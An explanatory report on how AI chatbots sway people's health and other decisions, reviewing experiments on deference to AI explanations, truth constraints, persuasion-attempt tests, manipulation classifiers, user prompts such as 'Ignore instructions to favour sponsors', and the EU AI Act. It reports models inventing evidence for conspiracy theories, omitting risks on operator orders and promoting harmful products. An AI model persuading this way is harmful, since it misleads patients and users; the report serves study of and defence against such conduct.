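Real patients can also check other sources. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied this in *The Decision to Verify*, using general-knowledge questions rather than health questions. They showed 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong, and let them use any other source. A browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

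People still accepted wrong answers, and some rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and hardly at all on the answer. Some participants always checked and others never did. Better sources would do little for people who never look at them. People also agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's, which fits the health experiment. But a patient with a breast lump has more reason to check than these participants, who earned only 10 pence a question.

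### What an explanation does to a layperson

Most health chatbots give reasons with their answers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that such reasons mostly make people follow the AI rather than help them judge whether it is right. In the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI gave its own verdict on each photograph, which was right for ten and wrong for two.

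Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how confident it was. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the verdict, some saw similar photographs, and some read an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how the AI's help changed the share of moles people judged correctly.

| What people saw with the verdict | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
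|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation produced both the largest gain and the largest loss because it led people to follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. If the explanation had helped people think, the loss should have been smaller, since they could have compared the reasons with the photograph and seen that they didn't fit. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that they were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

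The explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case, the AI called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and the explanation read "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and a reader who looked back at the photograph could find some. Laypeople got both the claim and the standard for judging it from the explanation, so they had nothing independent to check it against.

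Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability p, the average effect is:

change in accuracy = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

The written explanations produce a gain of 13.4 points when the AI is right and a loss of 21.1 points when it is wrong. With ten right verdicts out of twelve, the average gain is about 7.7 points. The average effect would become harmful only if the AI were right less than 61% of the time, so an honest tool that does better than that helps laypeople on average, even if they follow it blindly.

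The calculation changes when an operator has a product to sell. A supplement company's chatbot recommends the supplement whether or not the customer needs it, so its errors aren't random. For customers who don't need it, p is close to zero and only the loss remains. Laypeople benefit from deferring to a good medical tool, but the same deference would make this chatbot effective at selling the supplement.

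### Whether expertise protects

The 153 primary care physicians in the same research had the harder task of looking at photographs of skin diseases and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong suggestions from the AI hardly affected their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead researcher Orson Xu says that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, but for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence.

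This is plausible, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, while the laypeople judged 69.7% of moles correctly in a task where guessing would have scored 50%. A physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another doesn't become less accurate, so the steady scores don't show whether the physicians rejected the AI's mistakes or would have been wrong anyway.

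Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than physicians were fully deferential, which the researchers defined as being right only when the AI was right. The gap was about 7 percentage points after adjustment for other differences. This supports the idea that experience protects against deference, although a student who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the disease would also count as deferential.

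The share of physicians who were fully deferential also rose by 19 points when they saw the AI's suggestion and written explanation before making their own diagnosis. With roughly 19 physicians in each version of the experiment, that is three or four people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Among laypeople, the rise was about 8 points and could have been chance. If seeing the AI's answer first does increase deference, patients are at a disadvantage, since many ask a chatbot because they have no diagnosis of their own.

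Expertise gave much less protection to the physicians whom Barrit and colleagues' rigged assistant led into harmful decisions in their own field. The skin AI made unintentional mistakes and gave one explanation per photograph, while the rigged assistant repeatedly steered physicians towards the harmful option. Physicians may be good at catching an AI's accidental errors but much worse at resisting an AI that argues for an error.

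A study of medical students shows more clearly who gives in to AI advice, because it recorded what they believed before they saw the advice. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 cases each and asked them to choose among five drugs. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be correct, then read advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The advice was right in 73% of cases, and half the students also got an explanation.

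Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Wrong advice hurt accuracy most, by 12.4 points, among students who had done well on an earlier test but were unsure of their answers. Weak students who were confident gained the most from explanations overall.

This can be consistent with the finding that expertise protects people. A good student often starts with the right drug and can be talked out of it, while a weak student, like a physician facing an obscure rash, is often wrong already. The good students also had far less practice than the physicians. Knowledge seems to protect people who trust it enough to reject a fluent argument, and these students knew the answer but weren't sure of it. Many patients are probably just as unsure of what they know about their own bodies. A woman may know from experience that a drug makes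 her dizzy, but still give in when a chatbot explains why it shouldn't.

A chatbot could try to prevent this by stating how sure it is. Khanna and colleagues also tested this, giving some students a single recommendation and others two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. They then counted how often students changed their beliefs as though the AI were more accurate than it was. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, this happened in 64% of cases with probabilities and 76% without them. With an explanation, the figures were 76% and 77%. The probabilities made students more careful only when the advice came without an explanation.

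### Whether humility protects

In the Polish experiment on exercise and mental health, doubting their own knowledge seemed to help students resist pseudoscience. The 99 students each rated an accurate, mildly pseudoscientific or absurd dialogue and answered nine questions about their *intellectual humility*, the awareness that their knowledge of health is limited and may be wrong. Rządeczka and colleagues found that humbler students rated the pseudoscientific dialogues as less credible, with a correlation of −0.39 for the mild version and −0.46 for the absurd one. The correlation for the accurate dialogue was only −0.04, so humbler students were not more suspicious of everything.

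A defence against bad advice should produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin. With so few readers per dialogue, the correlation for the mild version could be anywhere from −0.06 to −0.64. The correlations for the accurate and absurd dialogues did not differ significantly, though a combined analysis of all three groups found a significant difference. Humbler students may also have known more about health. Disbelief didn't clearly change what students would do, because their willingness to share the dialogue with someone seeking similar advice did not differ significantly between the three versions.

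The humble students in Poland resisted bad advice, while the good but unsure students in China gave in to it. A likely reason is that the Polish students judged a finished dialogue they had taken no part in, whereas the Chinese students had already committed to an answer when an AI gave them reasons to abandon it. Doubt may protect people if it leads them to check a claim, but it may make them easier to mislead if they let the chatbot settle the matter, as a patient who is worried at two in the morning is more likely to do.

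### The dispute over epistemic vigilance

There is a more general reason to expect people to resist. In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed that humans have *epistemic vigilance*, an evolved tendency to check what others tell them, because anyone who believed everything would be easy to exploit. People check whether the source is competent and means well, and whether the content fits what they already know.

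*Sophistry on steroids* (2025), by the philosopher Robin McKenna, relies on this idea to argue that some fears about persuasive AI are overblown. Advertising and propaganda usually have small effects on what people think, which McKenna attributes to vigilance. If people's vigilance limits persuasion, better technology may not make persuasion much more effective. The supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues fits this view, since chatbots using a leading model did little better than six review cards.

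Ari Deller disagrees. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes and may not become equally truthful. McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, sets out the steps of the argument before replying to it:

1. Developers can train a model towards whatever they can measure. They can tell when people are persuaded, but on hard questions they often can't tell whether an answer is true.
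2. Models will therefore get better at arguing for any conclusion, including false ones, and many of the convincing arguments that people meet will be bad ones.
3. Once that happens, the fact that an argument convinces you is no longer a good sign that it is correct.

Philosophers call the result an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to stop relying on your evidence that isn't evidence for the opposite view. Deller compares it to testing diamonds. Jewellers could recognise a diamond by how well it conducts heat until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a cheaper stone that passes the same test. After that, a stone that passed might still be a diamond, but passing no longer showed that it was one.

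In response to the point about vigilance, Deller argues that vigilant people will either still find AI arguments convincing, in which case vigilance doesn't protect them, or become so suspicious that they reject good arguments along with bad ones. If its result holds, the COVID-19 experiment is a mild example of the second possibility, because people who were wary of the AI were less willing to accept a true correction.

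McKenna accepts that AI threatens our ability to learn from arguments but thinks Deller misidentifies the cause, which is the number of arguments AI can produce on every side of a question with almost no effort. McKenna gives four reasons for preferring this explanation. It doesn't depend on a forecast, because current models are already about as persuasive as people. It is compatible with people being vigilant, since even good checking fails when there is too much to check. It fits the diamond story better, because the heat test for diamonds lost its value when moissanite became common, and a few fakes would have done little harm. And it explains why we still trust human intellectuals, who also produce persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions, but do so slowly.

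Evidence from outside health suggests that much of an AI's persuasive power in a single conversation comes from how much it can say. *Believe Me*, a newsletter article, describes research in which AI systems competed with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional fundraisers to change people's minds. It reports that humans caught up only when the researchers limited the AI to answers of human length at human speed. This fits the political experiments in which packing in facts increased persuasion more than anything else did. Deller could still reply that the reason an AI wins makes no difference to the listener.

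The two accounts imply different kinds of caution for patients. If Deller is right, the woman prescribed a statin should give little weight to how convincing an answer feels, even if she reads only one. She would need a check that doesn't depend on her own judgement of the argument, such as her doctor's reason for prescribing the drug. This advice already makes sense for today's models, because merely fluent explanations misled laypeople in the mole study.

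If McKenna is right, the danger grows as a reader consults more sources. She might ask a chatbot, then search the web and find a clinic's blog, forty patient reviews and a forum thread. AI may have written any of them. She can't examine them all, so she may go by the number on each side or stop at one that suits her. A supplement company could therefore try to turn her against statins by publishing a thousand ordinary arguments, even if it can't write an irresistible one.

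But McKenna's picture of a market flooded with arguments from all sides fits politics better than most health decisions. Few companies have a reason to argue about one woman's statin, and many patients stop after the first answer. McKenna also worries that a few powerful actors may come to dominate the supply of arguments. That worry applies more directly to patients, since most Americans who use AI for health use the same chatbot. Even a patient who compares several chatbots may not get independent opinions. All six models that Chen and colleagues tested after the Sichuan experiment were more cautious about medicines than about tests, so a patient who asked them all would probably have mistaken their shared slant for confirmation.

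## Safeguards in the model, the interface and the user's training

Because patients often miss slanted advice or accept it anyway, the best protection would be a model that doesn't give it. Developers can partly achieve this. In experiments outside health, a short instruction to be truthful made a model much worse at spreading false beliefs, but the model could still mislead people with facts.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

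In these experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that belief could move in either direction. An AI then argued for the theory with about half the participants and against it with the rest. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

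GPT-4o raised belief by an average of 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against one, a difference that could be due to chance. A version without guardrails gave similar results. Nearly all the theories were false, so the AI should have done better when it argued against them if people could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 moved people further when it promoted theories (23.2 points) than when it refuted them (17.1), while Gemini 3 Pro moved them less when it promoted theories (16.1) than when it refuted them (25.3).

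The misleading arguments didn't make people suspicious either. People who heard GPT-4o argue for their theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard it argue against theirs, and they found it no more biased.

Truth did have an advantage in two respects. Very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In one experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. Arguments against a theory also had more effect on what people said they would post online. They cut the share of people willing to post in support of their theory by 24 percentage points, while arguments in favour raised it by no more than 9 points with any model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their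 reputation. Such caution would protect patients less, since they can stop taking a drug without telling anyone.

Afterwards, everyone who heard arguments for a theory read that the AI might have lied to them, and a second AI then rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below its starting level. False beliefs from an AI are therefore not especially hard to undo, at least within minutes. But the second AI had a transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions. A pharmacist who wants to correct a chatbot's advice rarely has either, and may not know that the patient asked a chatbot. The researchers also measured belief only after both steps, so some of the drop may have come from the warning rather than the rebuttal.

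### What an instruction to be truthful changed

A *truth constraint* limits a model to accurate claims, even when someone asks it to persuade. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, about 60% less than before. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against them, so the constraint did little or no harm to useful persuasion.

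The constraint worked in two ways. In 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o still argued for the theory but with weaker arguments, and its effect was 64% of what it had been earlier. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in GPT-4o's overall persuasive effect mainly to the conversations in which it changed sides, but by a rough calculation from their figures, the weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it.

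The researchers did not preregister this experiment and call its results exploratory. They also withdrew the permission to lie at the same time as they introduced the demand for truth, so the demand may not account for all of the improvement.

Much of the remaining effect probably came from selective use of true claims. Only 5.9% of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were now false, down from 22.8%, but it could still stress suggestive facts or leave out context. False claims had not been essential to persuasion even before the constraint. When ordinary GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, about as much as in the average one.

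An operator who wants to mislead people can leave a truth constraint out of the system prompt, so a dependable constraint has to come from the developer's training. The fourth experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, to test whether any of them already had a similar constraint. The table shows what each model did when the researchers told it to argue for a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
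|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused in 16% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62%, so the people it was supposed to mislead believed the theory less afterwards. A developer can evidently build a model that mostly resists an instruction to lie. The other three models mostly followed the instruction, even though they also had their developers' usual guardrails.

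### Why accuracy is not enough in health

A truth constraint works well against conspiracy theories because a model limited to facts can find little support for a false theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the participants' theories as false. It works less well for medical choices because a model can cite facts against almost any treatment. The answer that discouraged the 58-year-old woman from taking her statin would satisfy a truth constraint, as would the consent text that omitted the risk of bleeding.

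Instructing chatbots to be honest may still help in health communication. In the supplement experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot told not to deceive changed fewer minds than the one told to manipulate, although their instructions also differed in ways unrelated to honesty.

A health chatbot also needs a rule about completeness, like doctors' existing duty to tell patients about benefits, risks and alternatives. If a chatbot had to cover all three before steering anyone towards or away from a treatment, the woman would have learned that statins prevent heart attacks.

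Such a rule is harder to write than a truth constraint because the facts that matter depend on the patient. A woman on the contraceptive pill needs to know that St John's wort interacts with it, but her father doesn't. The model would have to ask about other medicines before it answered. Including everything wouldn't solve the problem, because a patient can miss the one side effect that matters in a list of sixty.

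The developer would also have to train the model to disobey an operator who tells it not to discuss drug interactions, while still letting the operator limit the chatbot to questions about the operator's products. GPT-5.2's refusals don't show that it would disobey such an instruction. It resisted orders to support theories that were mostly false, but the herbal shop's claim that St John's wort can relieve mild depression is true.

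### Testing whether a model is willing to persuade

Developers can check how a model responds to an order to persuade before they release it. Kowal and colleagues designed a test that counts persuasion attempts, whether or not they succeed, so no real person has to hear the harmful arguments. The researchers tell the model to persuade someone of a statement, and it talks for three rounds with GPT-4o, which plays a person who disagrees. Another model then judges whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time. The judging model gives only a yes or no, because it failed almost completely when asked to grade the strength of an attempt on a 100-step scale.

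In 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI found that every model it tested argued for harmless statements, and many also argued for clearly harmful ones, such as calls for violence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for the harmful statements in most cases, and Claude 4 Opus in about 30%. FAR.AI told the developers about these results. Newer models then made far fewer such attempts, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, although the developers may already have been working on the problem.

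The improvement did not extend to every model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro did so on about 90% when set to reason briefly before answering and on about 25% when set to reason at length. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are out of date, but they show that a good result for one version or setting is weak evidence about the next.

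Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control of AI. These models improved on violent topics, which slanted health advice resembles even less. Refusal would often be the wrong response in health, because a health service may want a chatbot that tries to persuade smokers to quit. A better test for health would ask a model the same patient's question under a neutral instruction and under a sales instruction, then count the important facts missing from the second answer. The researchers who studied consent texts used a similar comparison to find the missing risk of bleeding, and a developer could automate it for hundreds of drugs.

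A general persuasion score cannot replace such a test. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. In one, the model tried to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, and in another it played a con artist asking for money. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

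Refusals explain part of the disagreement. A model that refuses to manipulate scores zero, just like a model that tries and fails, although the first could become dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. Dementaviciute and colleagues also cite a study of six models by Zaman and colleagues, in which the models that manipulated most in one setting were often not those that manipulated most in another. A hospital choosing a chatbot would learn more by testing it with the hospital's own system prompt and its patients' typical questions.

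An operator that trains a model further should test it again afterwards. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of harmless persuasion. The model then argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of tests, up from 23%, even though it had not been told to persuade. If larger models behave in the same way, a company that trains a chatbot to encourage exercise could make it pushier about other things.

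### Safeguards aimed at tactics

Most safety measures try to prevent harmful outcomes, such as a patient stopping a necessary drug. El-Sayed and colleagues propose that developers should also target the mechanisms of persuasion, the psychological processes through which a text influences people. They reason that whether an answer will harm someone depends on who reads it, but a developer can recognise false urgency or a threat without knowing the reader.

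El-Sayed and colleagues rank these mechanisms by how likely each is to harm a person's ability to decide. Deception and manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest. Human-like behaviour, building rapport and changing how the options are presented rank below them. Tailoring ranks lowest because it can mean just choosing the reasons that matter to someone. They say the ranking "is not an exact science".

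They suggest several ways to act on it:

- *Instructions.* A developer or operator can tell the model which tactics to avoid. This is cheap, but small changes in wording can make it fail unpredictably.
- *Classifiers.* A second model can check each reply for manipulative tactics and block it. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and turning people against an out-group. Simpler classifiers that learn from only a few examples are easy to evade.
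- *Training on feedback.* Developers can penalise manipulative replies during training. But human raters may not notice manipulation, or may even like it, as the high user ratings for some of Claude's distorting conversations suggest.
- *Looking inside the model.* Researchers could try to detect manipulation in the model's internal computations, which would work even if its text fooled every human reader. In 2024, the methods for doing this had serious limitations.

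El-Sayed and colleagues describe these measures but don't test whether they protect anyone. The classifiers they mention target tactics that are visible in the text. Removing appeals to fear and guilt would make conversations fairer but might not make them less persuasive, since such appeals were associated with less persuasion in Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations.

Leaving out important facts is harder to catch because a classifier has to know what is missing. El-Sayed and colleagues call this cherry-picking and rank it in the middle, as one way of changing how options are presented, but for health it belongs near the top. Some related problems are easier to fix. For example, people may judge an operation differently if they hear that 90% of patients survive than that 10% die, so a developer could require the model to give both figures.

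### What a user can type

AI labels and fact-checking buttons do little to protect users from an answer that is true but one-sided. Changing the question can help more. Maier and colleagues found that asking for a neutral table nearly eliminated sponsored flight recommendations, and they compared that request with three other short additions to the question. The accompanying table shows the results for the ten open-weight models among the 12 they tested.

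| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

When the user asked for a table, nine of the 12 models never recommended the sponsored flight, two did so 1% of the time and one did so 8% of the time. The user's request also worked better than an operator's instruction in the system prompt. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials with neither, in 26% when the system prompt told it to serve only the customer, and in none when the user asked for the table.

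The table probably helped less than the title *Just Ask for a Table* suggests. The request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without the table. Patients rarely have such a simple rule for choosing a drug, since the best one isn't necessarily the cheapest or the one with the fewest side effects. A patient could ask the chatbot for the main benefits, serious risks and alternatives, given their age and other medicines, before it recommends anything. This seems sensible, but Maier and colleagues tested only flight choices.

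Maier and colleagues also describe an exception for harmful products. When the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 conversations with a user in financial distress, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. They argue that asking the model to compare options would not help here, because someone in distress isn't in a position to shop around. They did not test this, but another reason to agree is that comparing bad options only helps someone choose among them. A man with chronic pain who compares three clinics selling unproven stem cell injections may still buy one from the cheapest clinic. To protect him, the model would have to refuse to promote such treatments or add the option of having none of them.

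### Teaching people to recognise persuasion

Another approach is to prepare people before they see a misleading message. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people tactics common in false claims. The researchers first had a language model identify the tactics in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, about 17% of them on health. They then sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and hiding information.

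In the full training, people read about the 13 groups, practised spotting them in three claims and read a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't make a claim false. The experiment included 749 American adults, some of whom got only part of the training, a simple reminder to think about accuracy, or nothing. Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims about recent events, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers measured how well people told true from false like this:

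discernment = average rating of true claims − average rating of false claims

The full training raised discernment by an average of 0.23 points compared with no training, a difference that could be due to chance. It raised discernment by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about unfamiliar topics and made almost no difference on familiar ones. This is mildly encouraging for health, where patients often ask about unfamiliar topics. But only 85% of people finished the versions that taught tactics, compared with 92% for the others, and those who finished may have been more motivated. The simple reminder about accuracy had no measurable effect.

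Such training would probably do less against slanted answers from a chatbot. The false claims in the experiment were single statements, and a reader could look for suspicious tactics in their wording, but the statin answer was calm and friendly and named no enemies. People can learn that some messages hide information and still not know what a particular message has hidden. The list of tactics can also help people write falsehoods. When Guo and colleagues gave it to a language model, its false claims became slightly more believable to simulated readers.

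Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, taught people about the AI itself. One group spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They guessed the next word in a text, copied good answers and chose whichever of two replies would earn a higher reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with one of three AIs. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money by any means, and one recommended hotels, giving priority to some as "featured". None of the conversations led to a real payment.

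The role-play lowered the odds that people went along with the AI by 42%, although the confidence interval runs from 4% to 65%. If half of untrained people gave in, about 37% of trained people would. The researchers can't yet explain the effect. The role-play raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. They tested people straight after the role-play, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

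Practice with a helpful AI may not teach people to manage alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people first judged some items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and finally judged new items alone. Discussing an item with the chatbot raised their accuracy on it by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. People had become worse at spotting fakes but recognised real news as well as before.

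This is good evidence that the conversations built no lasting skill, but weaker evidence that they harmed the skill people already had. Every participant used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. People tended to do better alone if their chatbot asked guiding questions and worse if it gave the answer at once. Rani and colleagues examined many such patterns in a small group, so these two may also be due to chance. For health, the study suggests that a chatbot can talk someone out of one vaccine myth without making them better at recognising others.

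### Whether training lowers trust in good advice

Training that makes people doubt everything would also stop some of them from taking a drug they need. If it lowers belief in true and false claims by one point each, discernment (the gap between the two) stays the same, but fewer people believe that a vaccine is safe. Trials of such training should therefore measure how people respond to good advice as well as bad.

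The playbook training did not make people more doubtful of true claims about recent events, which they rated between 5.08 and 5.09 on average in all five groups. The reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood may help prevent such doubt. When Guo and colleagues gave the list of tactics without the reminder to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was simulating human readers, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82. They found no such fall in people. But they did not test medical advice, which people may be more likely to doubt after the training because good advice often appeals to authority and sometimes to justified fear. A patient who has learned to distrust both might become warier of a doctor who warns her about a stroke.

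The role-play looks riskier because it made people less likely to do what the AI wanted even when the AI was raising money for the children's charity. Fan and colleagues accept that it may have built general resistance, which could weaken useful persuasion such as encouragement to exercise. Trained people did show some signs of better judgement. Those who paid the dishonest AI paid less than untrained people who did so, and those who donated to the charity gave more than untrained donors. But few people paid the dishonest AI, so these differences may mean little.

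In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. If trust itself caused this, a campaign that lowered trust in AI would reduce both the harm from misleading chatbots and the benefit from honest ones.

An invented example shows the harm that could do. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a treatment, and it gives 900 of them good advice and 100 bad advice. Without training, half of each group follow the advice. If training reduces this to 37% in both groups, 13 fewer people follow bad advice, but 117 fewer follow good advice. The training would be worthwhile only if following bad advice did more than nine times as much harm as following good advice did good. That could be true for customers using a supplement seller's chatbot, but probably not for patients using a hospital's.

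Teaching a narrower habit might avoid this problem. Patients could learn to ask any chatbot what a doctor who disagreed with its answer would say. The woman with the statin would then probably have heard about heart attacks, and a patient who had received good advice would have lost only a minute.

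## Rules for developers, advertisers and health services

A patient who asks a chatbot for the other side of an argument may get it, but a law could require the chatbot's owner to provide it without being asked. European and American rules already cover some slanted health advice, mostly where someone is selling something or the harm is serious. They give much less protection to the 58-year-old woman who skipped her statin after a one-sided answer, because nobody was selling her anything.

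### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans supplying or using a manipulative AI system, but only if all three of these conditions hold. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice they would not otherwise have made. That choice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

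The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to an independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force. The amendment did postpone the duties for high-risk systems, by 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

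The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the EU's executive reads the ban, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with authority. The Commission says the ban can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation. This is close to the test by El-Sayed and colleagues, which also leaves out intention. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the developer has taken suitable precautions.

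One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise hard without rest or water. The ban would apply if some users could be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack, even if the developer did not intend this. A developer that warns users about errors and builds in safeguards may be excused when its model invents false information, but the Commission may not extend this leniency to systems meant for sensitive settings such as health.

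### A supplement seller's chatbot

Suppose the company that sells immune supplements offers its chatbot in the EU as a free wellness coach. The company has instructed it to promote its vitamin C tablets and not to mention the flu vaccine's effect on hospital admissions. The chatbot uses its three true statements to talk the 68-year-old woman out of her flu jab. It adds that vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system, a claim EU food law allows sellers to make about products that contain enough vitamin C.

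| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | How the Commission reads it | The supplement seller's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Supply or use of an AI system | Covers both the company that develops the system and the company that uses it | Met |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Includes presenting misleading information | Probably met, because the company ordered the omission |
| Impaired decision | An informed decision requires knowing the options and the risks and benefits of each | Probably met, because she never hears the vaccine's main benefit |
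| Significant harm | Depends on severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and whether the harm is reversible | Unclear |

The second row is less certain than it looks, because every statement was true. In discussing impaired decisions, the European Commission borrows the consumer-law principle that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A regulator would have to apply it to deceptive techniques as well.

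The last row is the hardest to judge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the vaccine would keep 1 in 500 people of her age out of hospital this winter, and that the chatbot talks 10,000 of them out of it. She will almost certainly stay out of hospital anyway, but about 20 of the 10,000 will be admitted because they skipped the vaccine. The Commission considers the number of people affected when it judges how serious a harm is, but it also says that the effect on each individual must be significant. The Act's wording includes harm to a "group of persons", which favours counting the 20 admissions, but the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Slanted advice would do most of its damage through small risks spread over many people, so the ban's value in health depends heavily on whether this kind of harm counts.

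Article 5 would not apply if the same chatbot used the same methods to sell a harmless sleep tablet for €20. Consumer law might apply, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, and it counts it as misleading to leave out information that an average consumer needs. But the directive protects buying decisions, so it fits the sale of the vitamin tablets better than the missed vaccination, which costs the woman no money but may do her far more harm.

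A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Age alone isn't enough, since the system must exploit a weakness connected with it, such as declining memory. The list doesn't include illness. Someone newly diagnosed with cancer may be especially easy to exploit, but only the first ban protects them unless their condition counts as a disability.

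### What a chatbot must disclose

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required developers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the *Digital Omnibus* gave developers of older systems extra time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but not to meet this disclosure requirement.

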